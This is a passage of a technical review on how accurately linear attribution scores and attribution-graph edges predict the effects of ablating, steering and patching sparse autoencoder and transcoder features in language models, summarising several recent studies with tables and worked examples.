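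The method allows all the features at a site to move together. If they do, each feature's score is its share of a joint effect, not the effect of changing that feature alone. The better fit in early layers then suggests that the method removed more error caused by each node's own curvature than it added through interactions.

### Ablating single features in four models

Researchers often look for the features behind a behaviour by checking which ones have activations statistically associated with it. They then steer or ablate those features, assuming that association predicts the effect of an intervention. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compared association-based predictions with linear scores.

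Association can differ from causal effect. Suppose two quantities in the residual stream are always equal and only the second affects the output. A regression of the output on the first gives a slope of 1, although changing the first alone has no effect. The gradient with respect to the first is correctly zero.

Guo and colleagues used residual-stream dictionaries for one layer in each of GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The prompts covered eleven tasks, including factual recall, arithmetic and IOI. The metric was the log-probability of the full answer, measured in standard deviations within each task. They chose candidate features on 7,063 prompts and reserved another 1,755 for evaluation.

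The candidates were chosen with a statistical test that estimates how much each feature contributes to predicting the output. This makes the sample more demanding than a list of every feature with a detectable effect. For ablation, 548 of the 756 feature-task pairs had an average linear score above 0.001 standard deviations in magnitude.

In the ablation test, Guo and colleagues set one feature to zero at every token except the first and left the error term unchanged. The linear score multiplies each token's shift by the gradient at that token and adds the products. They compared its prediction with that of a linear probe, here a regression of the answer's log-probability on the feature's value at the final token, fitted among prompts with the same task, answer and length.

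| Model | Pairs of feature and prompt | Correct sign, linear score | Correct sign, probe | Correlation with measured effect, linear score | Mean absolute error, linear score | Mean absolute error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1,795 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10,727 | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29,180 | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | 0.082 | 0.196 |
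| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,782 | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.009 | 0.308 |

The linear score had the correct sign in 91 to 97% of cases with a nonzero effect, compared with 17 to 35% for the probe. The probe did worse than guessing partly because it predicts no change when a feature is inactive at the final token, which Guo and colleagues count as a wrong sign. They also tried probes that average a feature over the prompt's tokens. These rarely predicted zero but still differed in sign from the linear score in 16 to 54% of cases, depending on the model and the type of average.

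The linear score predicts the sign of effects about as well in the two Gemma models as in GPT-2, but its correlations with the measured effects are much lower, at 0.57 and 0.60. It therefore explains only about a third of the variation in measured effects within a typical Gemma task. Large errors on a minority of features could produce this pattern, because the sign test counts every nonzero effect equally. It is unclear why the Gemma models do worse. Model size is an unlikely explanation, since Llama-3.1-8B has the highest correlation of the four models, although its sample contains few features.

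These results also depend on multiplying the shift by the gradient separately for each prompt before averaging. Suppose a feature has an activation of 2 on a prompt where the slope of M is −1, and is inactive on another prompt where the slope is 1. Setting the feature to zero gives linear scores of 2 and 0, which average to 1. Multiplying the average shift of −1 by the average slope of 0 would give 0.

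This mistake is serious for features because they are usually inactive, so their activations can vary a lot relative to their averages. When Guo and colleagues replaced each prompt's gradient with the average over other prompts in its group, the mean error rose from 0.026 to 0.054 in GPT-2 and from 0.009 to 0.032 in Llama-3.1-8B. It rose less in the Gemma models.

### Larger steering steps

Steering adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the residual stream, and the researcher chooses the multiple. For this test, Guo and colleagues chose the features with the largest probe coefficients and steered them at the final prompt token, in both directions, by a quarter of each feature's standard deviation among similar prompts.

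They then divided the difference between the two resulting metric values by the distance between the two steered activations, and compared this measured slope with the gradient. The signs matched for all 380 feature-task pairs, and in each model the gradient explained more than 99.9% of the variation in the measured slopes. The probe's coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times too large.

This near-perfect agreement is weaker evidence about patching than it appears. The steps were so small that they typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%. Steering in both directions also cancels the quadratic term, which is usually the main source of error for a patch in one direction. For example, if M(s) = s − s²/4 and s = 0 in the base run, a step of 1 upward changes M by 0.75 and a step of 1 downward changes it by −1.25. Half the difference between those effects is 1, the slope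 at s = 0, even though the linear score is off by 0.25 for each step.

In a harder test with larger steps, Guo and colleagues checked whether the feature with the largest gradient, among those from the statistical test, also had the largest measured response. At least two such features were available in 28 combinations of a model and a task, and random choice would succeed in about 3.3 of them.

| Size of the steering step | Correct top feature by response per unit of steering | Correct top feature by total response |
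|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 28 | 28 |
| 2 standard deviations | 27 | 26 |
| 5 standard deviations | 19 | 20 |
| 10 standard deviations | 17 | 17 |
| Maximum activation | 16 | 18 |
| Twice the maximum activation | 10 | 12 |
| Five times the maximum activation | 5 | 10 |

In the last three rows, the step is a multiple of the feature's largest activation on the evaluation prompts. Guo and colleagues add this step to the feature's existing activation, so even a step equal to that maximum can take the feature beyond its observed range. At that step size, the response per unit differed from the gradient by more than half the gradient's magnitude for 4 to 24% of the features, depending on the model. At five times the maximum, the difference was that large for 65 to 74% of the features.

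The gradient predicted the direction of the response better than its size. For a step equal to the maximum activation, the gradient still had the correct sign for about 95 to 98% of the features. That step was already substantial, since it changed the model's most probable first answer token in 5 to 22% of cases. A step five times as large changed that token in 30 to 68% of cases.

These tests also average over both steering directions, so they don't measure the quadratic error of an ordinary patch. When a feature is pushed in only one direction, the linear score will probably fail somewhat sooner than these percentages suggest. Patching from a source run is less extreme in one respect, because each feature receives an activation it had on another prompt.

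### Many tokens and many features

A feature that is active at several tokens receives a separate shift at each one. The linear score treats those shifts as independent, but attention and later MLPs can combine them. To second order, its error is

½ Σₜ Σᵤ δₜᵀHₜᵤδᵤ

where δₜ is the feature's shift at token t and Hₜᵤ contains the second derivatives for activations at tokens t and u. With n tokens, the sum has n terms for individual tokens and n(n − 1) for interactions between them.

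For example, suppose again that M(s) = s − s²/4, and that a feature adds 1 to s at each token where it is active. If it is active at one token, the linear score is 1 and the true effect is 0.75. If it is active at three tokens, the linear score is 3 but the true effect is still 0.75. Real tokens usually interact less strongly than this, and their interactions can have opposite signs.

This may help explain why the GPT-2 correlation was 0.94 in Guo and colleagues' ablation test but above 0.999 in Zhang and Wang's test. Both tests used residual-stream dictionaries of the same width from the same developer, at nearby layers. But they also used different tasks and different methods of choosing features, so they don't show that the number of tokens caused the difference.

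Several features ablated together can interact in the same way. Guo and colleagues ablated each task's selected features jointly, then repeated the ablation with a smaller shift. In all four models, the error of the linear score fell roughly with the square of the shift's size, as the Taylor expansion predicts. They had expected interactions between features to cause more than half of the error at the full shift in at least three models, but found this only in Gemma-2-9B. In the other models, much of the error presumably came from the individual features, including interactions between the tokens where each feature was active.

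Their worked example from Gemma-2-9B shows how much results can vary between two prompts, one asking for the language of Turkey and the other for the language of Lebanon.

| Prompt | Ablated | Length of the shift | Linear score | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | Feature 102779 | 97.0 | 0.012 | 0.015 |
| Turkey | Feature 99439 | 24.2 | 0.224 | 0.201 |
| Turkey | Ten features | 85.7 | 0.479 | 0.381 |
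| Lebanon | Feature 102779 | 18.6 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| Lebanon | Feature 99439 | 15.3 | 0.049 | 0.045 |
| Lebanon | Ten features | 88.2 | 0.187 | 0.188 |

For the ten features together, the linear score is 26% too high on the Turkey prompt but almost exact on the Lebanon prompt. Scores and measured effects didn't agree on a third prompt, about Italy. Guo and colleagues chose the example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the range of outcomes but not how common each one is.

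Linear scores can help choose a set of features even when they don't predict the set's exact effect. In a further test, Guo and colleagues chose up to ten features per task by their summed linear scores and ablated them on held-out prompts. In all 28 combinations of model and task, these sets had larger average effects than sets chosen by correlation, a rank test or probe coefficients. They beat the sets from the original statistical test in 23 of the 28, but the confidence interval for the average advantage over those sets included zero when the researchers allowed for variation between tasks.

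### Whether small shifts explain the better fit

Linear scores should have a smaller relative error for smaller shifts, and the steering results support this for individual features. It is harder to tell whether smaller shifts also explain why the scores appear to fit features better than heads.

The clearest supporting evidence comes from GPT-2's residual stream, where Zhang and Wang patched the whole vector at one layer and token. The median error of the linear score was 42.1%, far worse than the results for single features would suggest. The linear scores of the features and the error term at a site add up to the score of the whole vector. If the features' own scores are nearly exact, most of the 42.1% must therefore come from the error term or from interactions that appear only when many parts change together. The two experiments used different tasks, so this inference is tentative.

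The results of the second-order correction also fit the idea that features usually have shorter effective shifts than heads. If a shift is short enough, the quadratic term accounts for most of the linear score's error, so one correction removes nearly all of it. The correction removed 81.5% and 85.5% of the mean absolute error for GPT-2 features, compared with 54.1% for GPT-2 heads in the landmark experiment. However, the landmark prompts changed several tokens at once, which probably made the heads' shifts larger than they would be on IOI.

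The length of a shift isn't enough to predict the error of its linear score. On the Turkey prompt, the shift of feature 102779 was four times as long as that of feature 99439, but its linear score had a much smaller absolute error. The error also depends on how strongly M curves in the direction of the shift, so a long shift can cause little error if M barely responds in that direction.

Heads show a similarly mixed pattern when Zhang and Wang change the replacement. Setting a head to zero usually removes a large part of its activation, so one would expect larger errors than with an activation from another prompt:

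| Model and task | Median error with an activation from another prompt | Median error with zero |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 4.9% | 13.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 17.0% | 19.2% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 13.3% | 9.4% |

The first two models fit this expectation, but Pythia-410M doesn't. Zhang and Wang don't give the average shift for each replacement, so zero may have been the smaller change in that model.

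Some of the apparent advantage of features could also come from testing them later in the model. The feature test used only layers 5 and 9, whereas GPT-2's heads span all twelve layers. Heads in the first few layers have more of the network after them, and Zhang and Wang found that the Hessians of these heads change faster.

A direct test would pair heads and features at similar depths, on the same prompts, and scale their shifts so that both change the length of the residual stream by the same amount. If the relative errors became equal, the size of the shifts would explain the original difference in error. If features still had smaller errors, linear scores would have to be more accurate along their directions.

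## Tests of linearised edges between features

Researchers compute the edges between features in two ways. Marks and colleagues multiply gradients to estimate how much of the metric's change passes from one feature through another. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) calculate how much one feature contributes to the input of another while the attention weights stay fixed. In the available tests, first-order edges almost always predict whether a feature's input will rise or fall. They are much worse at predicting which features will be active after an intervention, at least in dictionaries that keep a fixed number of features active.

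### The product of gradients

Suppose that feature u comes before feature d, and a researcher wants to know how much of u's effect on the metric M passes through d. Measuring this directly takes two interventions. The first replaces u's activation in the base run and records the new value of d. The second restores u, sets d to the recorded value and measures the change in M. Marks and colleagues estimate the result with a product:

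(∂M/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · δu

where δu is the shift in u. The last two factors estimate how far d moves, and the first converts that movement into a change in M. For example, suppose u falls by 0.5, d changes by 0.3 for each unit of u, and M changes by 0.5 for each unit of d. The edge then scores 0.5 × 0.3 × (−0.5) = −0.075.

The derivative ∂d/∂u should cover only the direct routes from u to d. If a route passes through another node of the graph, its effect already appears on the edges into and out of that node, so including it in the direct edge would count it twice. With this restriction, the chain rule implies that the scores of the edges leaving u add up to u's own linear score, as long as they include the edges to error terms and to the output. Marks and colleagues keep the edges whose average score exceeds a threshold in absolute value, and they use a separate threshold for nodes.

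The product assumes that d responds linearly to u and that M responds linearly to d, and either approximation may be inaccurate. The first fails most obviously when d is inactive in the base run. The ReLU in the dictionary's encoder then has a slope of zero, so every edge into d scores zero, even if patching u would switch d on.

### The transcoder edge

Like Ge and colleagues, Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLPs with transcoders and fix the attention weights, so that a feature's input responds linearly to earlier features. Their transcoder is cross-layer, so each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the reconstructed MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For each prompt, they also fix the layer normalization divisors at their values from the original run and add the transcoder's errors back in.

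Everything between two features then consists of multiplication by constants and addition. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t takes five steps to compute:

1. Run the model on the prompt and save the attention weights, the normalization divisors and the feature activations.
2. Take t's encoder vector, which is the direction that t reads from the residual stream at its own layer and token.
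3. Pass this vector backward through the model as a gradient, treating the attention weights, normalization divisors and MLP outputs as constants.
4. At each layer where s writes to the residual stream before t reads it, take the dot product of the backward vector with the direction that s writes. The sum of these products is the weight w.
5. Multiply w by the activation of s.

The first three steps don't depend on s, so one backward pass is enough for all edges into t. Those edges add up to t's input, called its preactivation.

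Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, describe these edge weights as exact direct effects, conditional on the attention weights and normalization divisors. The effects are direct because they exclude routes through other features, which the graph shows as paths of several edges. They are exact only for the target's input. JumpReLU, a nonlinear function, then converts that input to the activation by returning it unchanged above a threshold and returning zero below it. Suppose the target t has an input of 1.0 and a threshold of 0.8, and the source s contributes 0.3. Removing s lowers the input to 0.7, so t's activation falls from 1.0 to zero, a drop of more than three times the edge weight.

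With its error terms, the rewritten model exactly reproduces the original model's output on its prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, because it could still respond differently from the original to an intervention. They also ran a version without error terms, with attention computed as usual. With their largest transcoder for an 18-layer model, this version predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of the prompts tested, all of which the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence.

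### Why the raw weights differ

The two kinds of edge answer different questions, so their raw values aren't comparable:

| | Product of gradients | Transcoder edge |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | the metric, such as a difference in log-probability | the target feature's input |
| Change in the source | from its base value to its source-run value, or to zero | none, since the edge is the contribution of the whole activation |
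| Useful sum | edges leaving a node give that node's linear score | edges entering a feature give that feature's input |
| Attention weights | can change, to first order | fixed |

In the example above, suppose u has an activation of 2.0 in the base run and 1.5 in the source run. The product of gradients was −0.075. If the same two features belonged to a transcoder, the edge between them would be 2.0 × 0.3 = 0.6. The transcoder edge is positive because u supports d, while the product is negative because the patch weakens u and so lowers M.

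Transcoder edges can also be incomparable with each other if they enter different features. Multiplying d's encoder vector and threshold by 10 and dividing its output direction by 10 leaves the model's output unchanged but increases u's edge to d from 0.6 to 6. The product of gradients doesn't change, just as a feature's linear score doesn't depend on the units of its activation. A single cutoff on raw transcoder edges would therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of scale, which is one reason to prune by influence on the output, as Ameisen and colleagues do.

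One can convert a transcoder edge into units of the metric by multiplying it by the derivative of M with respect to the target's input, and reversing the sign to describe removing the source. Here that gives −0.6 × 0.5 = −0.3. The product of gradients gives the same number if the patch sets u to zero, since 0.5 × 0.3 × (−2.0) = −0.3. The conversion works only if both methods use the same features and treat attention and normalization the same way.

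### Perturbing features and checking the graph

Ameisen and colleagues test their graphs by perturbing the original model in a feature's direction and checking whether other features and the output change as the graph implies. They describe the results as "generally qualitatively consistent", with some deviations. This qualitative agreement is better evidence for the direction of an edge than for its size.

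Hanna and Ameisen used transcoder graphs to look for planning in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One of their prompts ends "Someone who handles financial records is", and the model should continue with "an" because the word after that will be "accountant". In the 14-billion-parameter model's graph, features for "accountant" feed features that promote saying "a" or "an", and these promote the right article.

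The interventions supported this account. Setting the planning features to zero made "an" less probable on prompts that call for it. On prompts where a model had failed, multiplying the features by five made "an" more probable, but multiplying randomly chosen features didn't help. Neither intervention had much effect on prompts that call for "a", probably because the models default to "a".

Hanna and Ameisen then froze all the other features, so that the planning features could affect the output only directly. The effects became much weaker, and multiplying the planning features by five now hurt as often as it helped. This is good evidence that the indirect paths matter, and that a feature's direct edge to the output can be a poor guide to what happens when someone changes that feature. The experiment didn't test the size of any particular edge.

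In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) tested edges one at a time. They averaged the residual stream of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct over each turn of a conversation and trained dictionaries on the averages at four layers. Each node represents a feature over a whole turn, which keeps the graph of a long conversation small. They also tested ordinary dictionaries trained on single tokens, and nested dictionaries in which half of the features have to reconstruct the average.

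Their edge weight estimates the effect of a source feature on a target feature's input, averaged over the target's turn. In a turn-averaged dictionary, this weight is the source's activation multiplied by the gradient along the source's direction, averaged over the tokens of the source's turn.

For each graph, Der and colleagues took the 40 edges with the highest weights. They added a unit vector in the source feature's direction at every token of its turn and measured the change in the target's input. With 300 conversations and three kinds of dictionary, this came to 36,000 interventions. The sign of the edge matched the sign of the change for almost 100% of edges on average, and for 95% (38 of 40) in the worst graph.

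The sign result is strong, but it covers only the highest-weighted edges, where an error is least likely to reverse the sign. If nearly all of those edges were positive, a rule that always predicted an increase would also score close to 100%.

The sizes of the edge weights and the measured changes agreed less well. Token-level dictionaries had the highest Spearman correlation between the two, and nested dictionaries had the highest Pearson correlation. Turn-averaged dictionaries had weaker correlations, which Der and colleagues attribute to the loss of token-level detail when averaging.

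These correlations would fall short of 1 even if the model were perfectly linear, because the edge weight and the intervention measure different quantities. The edge weight includes the source's activation, whereas the intervention adds a vector of the same length for every feature. The intervention's effect also accumulates over all the tokens in the turn, whereas the edge weight averages over them. Suppose two features in the same ten-token turn have activations of 4 and 1 and average gradients of 0.1 and 0.3:

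| | Activation | Average gradient | Edge weight | Effect of the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First feature | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Second feature | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.0 |

The order reverses even with no approximation error. For turn-averaged features, neither difference can change a sign, so the sign agreement is the more informative result. Intervening in proportion to each feature's own activation would test the sizes more fairly.

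The correlations also fell as conversations grew from two turns to six. Der and colleagues suggest that longer sequences accumulate more of the higher-order effects that a gradient misses. Longer conversations may also contain turns of more varied length, which would lower the correlations for the reason given above.

### Frozen attention

A graph with fixed attention weights shows what a head moves from one token to another, but not why the head attended to that token. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model completes the acronym in the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, the word "National" has hardly any influence on the answer. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects where heads attend, which the graph can't represent.

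For some behaviours, this omission would remove a central part of the mechanism. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) describes three connections that earlier researchers found by path patching in GPT-2 Small on the IOI task. One runs from S-Inhibition heads, which suppress the repeated name, to Name Mover heads, which copy a name to the output. The S-Inhibition heads change the Name Movers' queries, and therefore which name the Name Movers attend to. When attention weights are fixed, this connection has no edge.

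In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) measured how much of a patch's effect on the output passes through attention weights. They patched the residual stream from a source run, then repeated the patch with all later attention weights held at their values from the base run. The part of the effect that disappeared must have passed through those weights. They tested six models with 124 million to one billion parameters, at 18,221 sites that the difference between the two prompts could reach.

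Freezing attention preserved 0.90 of the effect of patching the whole state at a site, summed over all sites. This suggests that freezing attention changes the effect fairly little when the patched state is one the model produces on another prompt. However, the sum gives most weight to sites with large effects. Some of these are probably at the final token in late layers, where few attention layers remain, so the 0.90 figure can hide sites where attention matters a great deal.

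They also patched single directions learned by distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that replacing only the state's component along it makes the model give the source run's answer. Patching these directions often changed the output more than patching the whole state. Freezing the attention weights removed 0.39 of the directions' summed effect and 0.58 of the amount by which they exceeded the whole state's effect, so attention weights account for most of the excess but less than half of the total effect.

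The difference can be large. In one case, using movie reviews as prompts for Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching the whole state at the verb "cherished" at layer 10 produced 0.09 of the effect of switching the entire prompt. The learned direction produced 0.86 at the same site, but its effect fell to 0.09 with attention frozen.

Patching part of the state can change a head's attention even when patching the whole state doesn't. Suppose the head's attention score equals the second of two coordinates, and the full patch changes the state by (1, 0), which leaves the score unchanged. A patch along only the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 changes the state by (0.5, 0.5), so it raises the score by 0.5. In the full patch, the remaining part, (0.5, −0.5), cancels this increase.

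The same thing could happen when a researcher ablates one dictionary feature. Several features may affect a head's attention in opposing ways, so that patching them together leaves it unchanged but removing one changes it. The share of 0.39 shouldn't be carried over to dictionary features, because distributed alignment search is trained to find directions with large effects on the answer, while a dictionary is trained for accurate and sparse reconstruction. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the average difference between two classes of prompt, a direction chosen without optimising for its effect on the answer, usually had about the same effect as the whole state.

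The product of gradients doesn't need fixed attention weights, so it can include first-order effects on queries and keys, but it misses these effects when a head's attention is saturated. Neither method represents a large change in attention well.

### A graph of whole components

Chen and colleagues built a linear graph of attention heads, MLPs and the embedding. They held the attention weights and the neurons' activations at their values from the forward pass, but also scored how much each component contributed to the quantities that determined those values. The graph therefore includes some of what a transcoder graph omits.

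The weight of an edge into a head is the standard deviation, across tokens, of the source component's contributions to the head's attention scores. The standard deviation is used because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax's output. For an edge into an MLP, the weight is the length of the vector that the source contributes to the neurons' inputs. Both weights are unsigned and can be calculated without gradients.

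To test the weights in Pythia-6.9B, Chen and colleagues added up each component's edges to all later attention heads and, separately, to all later MLPs. They subtracted the component's output from the inputs of one of the two groups and measured the change in perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. Over 156 knockouts, the average Spearman correlation within a layer between these sums and the changes in perplexity was 0.86 for attention and 0.90 for MLPs. In the five Pythia models they tested, from 160 million parameters upward, the correlations ranged from 0.72 to 0.96.

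The high correlations come from a favourable test. Chen and colleagues chose five components per layer, spread across the range of scores, so each correlation measures how well the scores order a few well-separated components. Each knockout also removes all of a component's edges of one kind at once, so the results show that the summed weights identify influential components, but not that the weight of any single edge is accurate.

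Chen and colleagues add that their graph measures contribution to the computation that took place, which can differ from causal effect. Components in layer 0 received high scores on IOI prompts, but they received similar scores on control prompts in which no name repeats, so they seem to act more like a constant bias than like part of the mechanism. Earlier patching had implicated heads in layers 2 to 6, and these heads appeared in the relevant part of the graph 30 to 70 percentage points less often on the control prompts.

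### When the dictionary selects different features

Der and colleagues tested edges only up to the target feature's input. An intervention can also change which features are active, and in a TopK dictionary this causes most of the error. A TopK dictionary calculates a score for every feature, keeps the k highest positive scores as activations and sets the rest to zero. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) studied pairs of TopK dictionaries trained on the residual stream at consecutive layers. In the main pair, from Pythia-70M, each dictionary has 32,768 features and keeps 16 of them active.

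A small invented dictionary with three features and k = 2 shows the problem. An intervention at the previous layer lowers the scores of features A and B slightly:

| | Score before | Score after | Activation before | Standard prediction | Activation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Feature B | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Feature C | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0 | 0 | 2.9 |

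The standard graph predicts the scores of A and B exactly, but it keeps the original selection, so it does not account for C replacing B. No score changed by more than 0.2, yet B's activation fell by 3.0 and C's rose by 2.9. The prediction's error is 97% as long as the true change, even though the example contains no curvature.

Li's procedure for real dictionaries has five steps:

1. Zero the activation of one active feature in the earlier dictionary, which removes that activation multiplied by the feature's direction from the residual stream.
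2. Run the next block of the model and encode the result with the later dictionary, to get the true change in its activations.
3. Use the derivative of the block before the intervention to predict the change in every score of the later dictionary.
4. For the standard graph, add the predicted changes to the features that were already active. For what Li calls the margin graph, add them to all the scores and select the top k again.
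5. Divide the length of each prediction's error by the length of the true change. An exact prediction scores 0, and predicting no change scores 1.

Li tested five public pairs of TopK dictionaries. Zeroing one feature changed which features were selected at the next layer in 74 to 89% of cases, depending on the pair. In those cases, the features that entered or left the selection accounted for an average of 73 to 84% of the squared length of the activation change. The activation of such a feature typically changed 6 to 10 times as much as its score.

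The median errors show how much selecting again helps:

| Dictionaries | Standard graph, feature set to zero | Selecting again, feature set to zero | Standard graph, feature reduced by 10% | Selecting again, feature reduced by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, Pythia-70M, layers 3 and 4 | 0.739 | 0.121 | 0.017 | 0.010 |
| TopK, Pythia-160M, layers 6 and 7 | 0.774 | 0.032 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| TopK, Pythia-70M-deduped, layers 3 and 4 | 0.794 | 0.128 | 0.018 | 0.010 |
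| ReLU, Pythia-70M-deduped, layers 3 and 4 | 0.075 | 0.022 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

The last two rows use the same model and layers but different selection rules. A ReLU dictionary keeps every positive score, so a feature enters or leaves at an activation of zero, without a jump. Zeroing a feature still moved some other feature across zero in 69% of cases, but these crossings accounted for only 5% of the change. The ReLU dictionaries were trained differently and reconstruct their layers somewhat less accurately, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the selection rule. Still, the difference between 0.794 and 0.075 is too large to attribute to curvature, because the same block lies between the two dictionaries in both rows.

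Li's other comparisons support the same conclusion. The standard graph and the margin graph use the same first-order derivative, so selecting again adds no information about curvature. Li proves that the margin graph would be exact if the block were linear along the intervention, so all of its remaining error comes from curvature. In the main Pythia-70M pair, the margin graph's remaining error is 0.121, while the standard graph's total error is 0.739.

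The benefit also depends on recalculating the cutoff. In one control, Li predicted every feature's score but compared it with the cutoff from before the intervention. With three intervention sizes combined, this control had a median error of 0.516, compared with 0.033 for the margin graph. Features compete for a fixed number of places, so a prediction has to account for changes in their competitors' scores.

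Correcting for the curvature of the softmax reduces the error much less. Across the same three intervention sizes, the margin graph's median errors on the public TopK pairs ranged from 0.013 to 0.033. Recomputing the attention weights exactly and then selecting again lowered this range only to 0.011–0.026.

Curvature matters when a researcher ablates many features together. In the main Pythia-70M pair, the margin graph had an error of 0.670 after ablation of all 16 active features, slightly worse than the standard graph's 0.631. Using five-point integrated gradients and then selecting again kept the error at or below 0.124.

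These results don't apply equally to every feature graph. Marks and colleagues' dictionaries follow a ReLU design, so abrupt changes of selection should have little effect on their edges. Ameisen and colleagues use JumpReLU, which Li didn't test. A JumpReLU feature also jumps when it crosses its threshold, but it doesn't displace another feature, so its error might lie between those of ReLU and TopK. Der and colleagues use a variant of TopK. Their near-perfect sign agreement is compatible with Li's large errors because they measured inputs before selection, while Li measured activations after it.

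Selection also affects how much a graph changes when the dictionary is retrained. Li trained several TopK dictionaries that differed only in their random starting point, and rewrote the features of one as sparse combinations of another's. This reconstructed 85% of the original graph's squared edge weights when the second graph could use all its features, but only 47% when it could use only its active ones. Restoring the 10% of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the difference. Two graphs of the same computation can therefore look more different than they are when a feature just above the cutoff in one dictionary is just below it in the other.

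Better predictions of the activations didn't improve Li's predictions of the model's output, because the error term changes along with the selection. The margin graph also doesn't save time on a small number of interventions. On an A100 GPU, predicting 48 interventions at one token took 10.3 milliseconds, while rerunning the block for each of them took 2.9 milliseconds and gave the exact activations.

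## How error terms are scored and what they do when removed

An error term contains everything the dictionary missed at one site and token, whereas a dictionary feature covers only one direction. Marks and colleagues trained dictionaries for 19 sites in Pythia-70M, so each token in their graphs has 19 error terms and more than 600,000 possible features. The error terms are hard to interpret, but removing even these few can ruin the model's performance.

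### One number for everything missing

The linear score of an error term, g·δε, is a single number, so opposing contributions inside the error term can cancel, as they can inside a head. In an invented example, a dictionary misses two directions that matter, and larger dictionaries learn first one and then both:

| Directions the dictionary has learned | Score of the first | Score of the second | Score of the error term | Total for the site |
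|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | in the error term | in the error term | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| The first | 0.30 | in the error term | −0.25 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.30 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.05 |

A low score for the error term doesn't show that the dictionary has captured what matters at the site. With the smallest dictionary, a threshold of 0.1 removes the error term, even though each missing direction would pass the threshold if it were a feature. The second dictionary is better, but its error term's score is five times as large in magnitude.

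Marks and colleagues noticed that error terms generally accounted for a smaller share of the total effect in graphs built with qualitatively better dictionaries, and they suggest using that share to measure dictionary quality. Because positive and negative scores can cancel, this measure would need to average absolute scores over many prompts and tasks.

Part of an error term's score can also come from features that the dictionary has already learned. The sparsity penalty favours small activations, so training may give a feature an activation of 0.9 where 1.0 would reconstruct the vector best. If a patch turns the feature off, the feature's contribution changes by −0.9 and the error term changes by −0.1 along the same direction. The error term then receives a ninth as much score as the feature.

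The usual measure of a dictionary's quality is the share of variance it explains, which is a poor guide to how much the missing part matters. Marks and colleagues also set each site's error term to zero on ordinary text and measured the rise in cross-entropy loss, which is higher when the model predicts the next token badly. Four of their dictionaries show how far the two measures can diverge:

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Rise in loss without the error term |
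|---|---|---|
| Attention output, layer 4 | 83% | 0.01 |
| MLP output, layer 2 | 99% | 0.11 |
| Residual stream, layer 0 | 92% | 0.24 |
| Residual stream, layer 2 | 96% | 0.55 |

The attention dictionary leaves 17% of the variance unexplained and the MLP dictionary only 1%, but removing the MLP error term raises the loss about eleven times as much as removing the attention error term. Explained variance weights all directions equally, while the effect on the output depends on how strongly later layers respond to each direction.

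### Two ways to put an error term in a graph

Marks and colleagues treat an error term like any other node. They keep it if its score passes the threshold and otherwise replace it with its average, and they also compute edges into it. Done directly, this would be slow. An error term in Pythia-70M has 512 entries, and differentiating each one with respect to the earlier nodes would take 512 backward passes. They get the same result with two:

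1. Compute the gradient of M with respect to the error term, and hold it constant.
2. Take the dot product of that gradient with the error term, which gives a single number.
3. Differentiate this number with respect to the earlier nodes, and multiply each derivative by the node's shift.

The resulting edge estimates how much of an earlier feature's effect on M passes through whatever the dictionary missed at that site. It doesn't identify which missing direction the feature changes. The graph can therefore show a false path from one feature through an error term to a later feature, if the first feature changes one missing direction and the later feature depends only on another.

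In the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, an error term has outgoing edges to later features and to the output but no incoming edges, because the method treats it as a constant. The outgoing edges show how much of a feature's input the transcoder leaves unexplained. If a feature's input is 1.0 and error terms contribute 0.4 of it, features and token embeddings explain only the remaining 0.6.

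The missing incoming edges can make an earlier feature look less important than it is. Suppose feature u adds 0.2 to the output through later features and 0.3 through MLP computation that the transcoder missed. In the attribution graph, u has an influence of only 0.2, and the other 0.3 appears to originate in the error term. Removing u from the original model would lower the output by 0.5. A graph with edges into error terms, like that of Marks and colleagues, could connect the 0.3 to u, but it wouldn't show what information the error term passed on.

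### Removing error terms from different sites

Marks and colleagues tested how much their graphs rely on error terms by measuring faithfulness on the subject–verb agreement tasks at a range of thresholds. They compared graphs in which error terms were eligible like other nodes, graphs with every error term removed, and graphs with only the attention and MLP error terms removed. Removing the residual stream's error terms severely disrupted the model and lowered the maximum faithfulness a graph could reach, however many features it contained. Removing only the attention and MLP error terms did less damage.

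The position of these sites probably explains much of the difference. An attention or MLP dictionary represents one contribution to the residual stream, so removing its error term leaves the other contributions intact. A residual-stream dictionary represents everything earlier layers have written at that token, so removing its error term changes all of it. Loss on ordinary text shows the same pattern. Removing one error term raised the loss by 0.01 to 0.05 for attention outputs, 0.06 to 0.15 for MLP outputs and 0.24 to 0.58 for the residual stream, although the three groups of dictionaries explain similar shares of variance.

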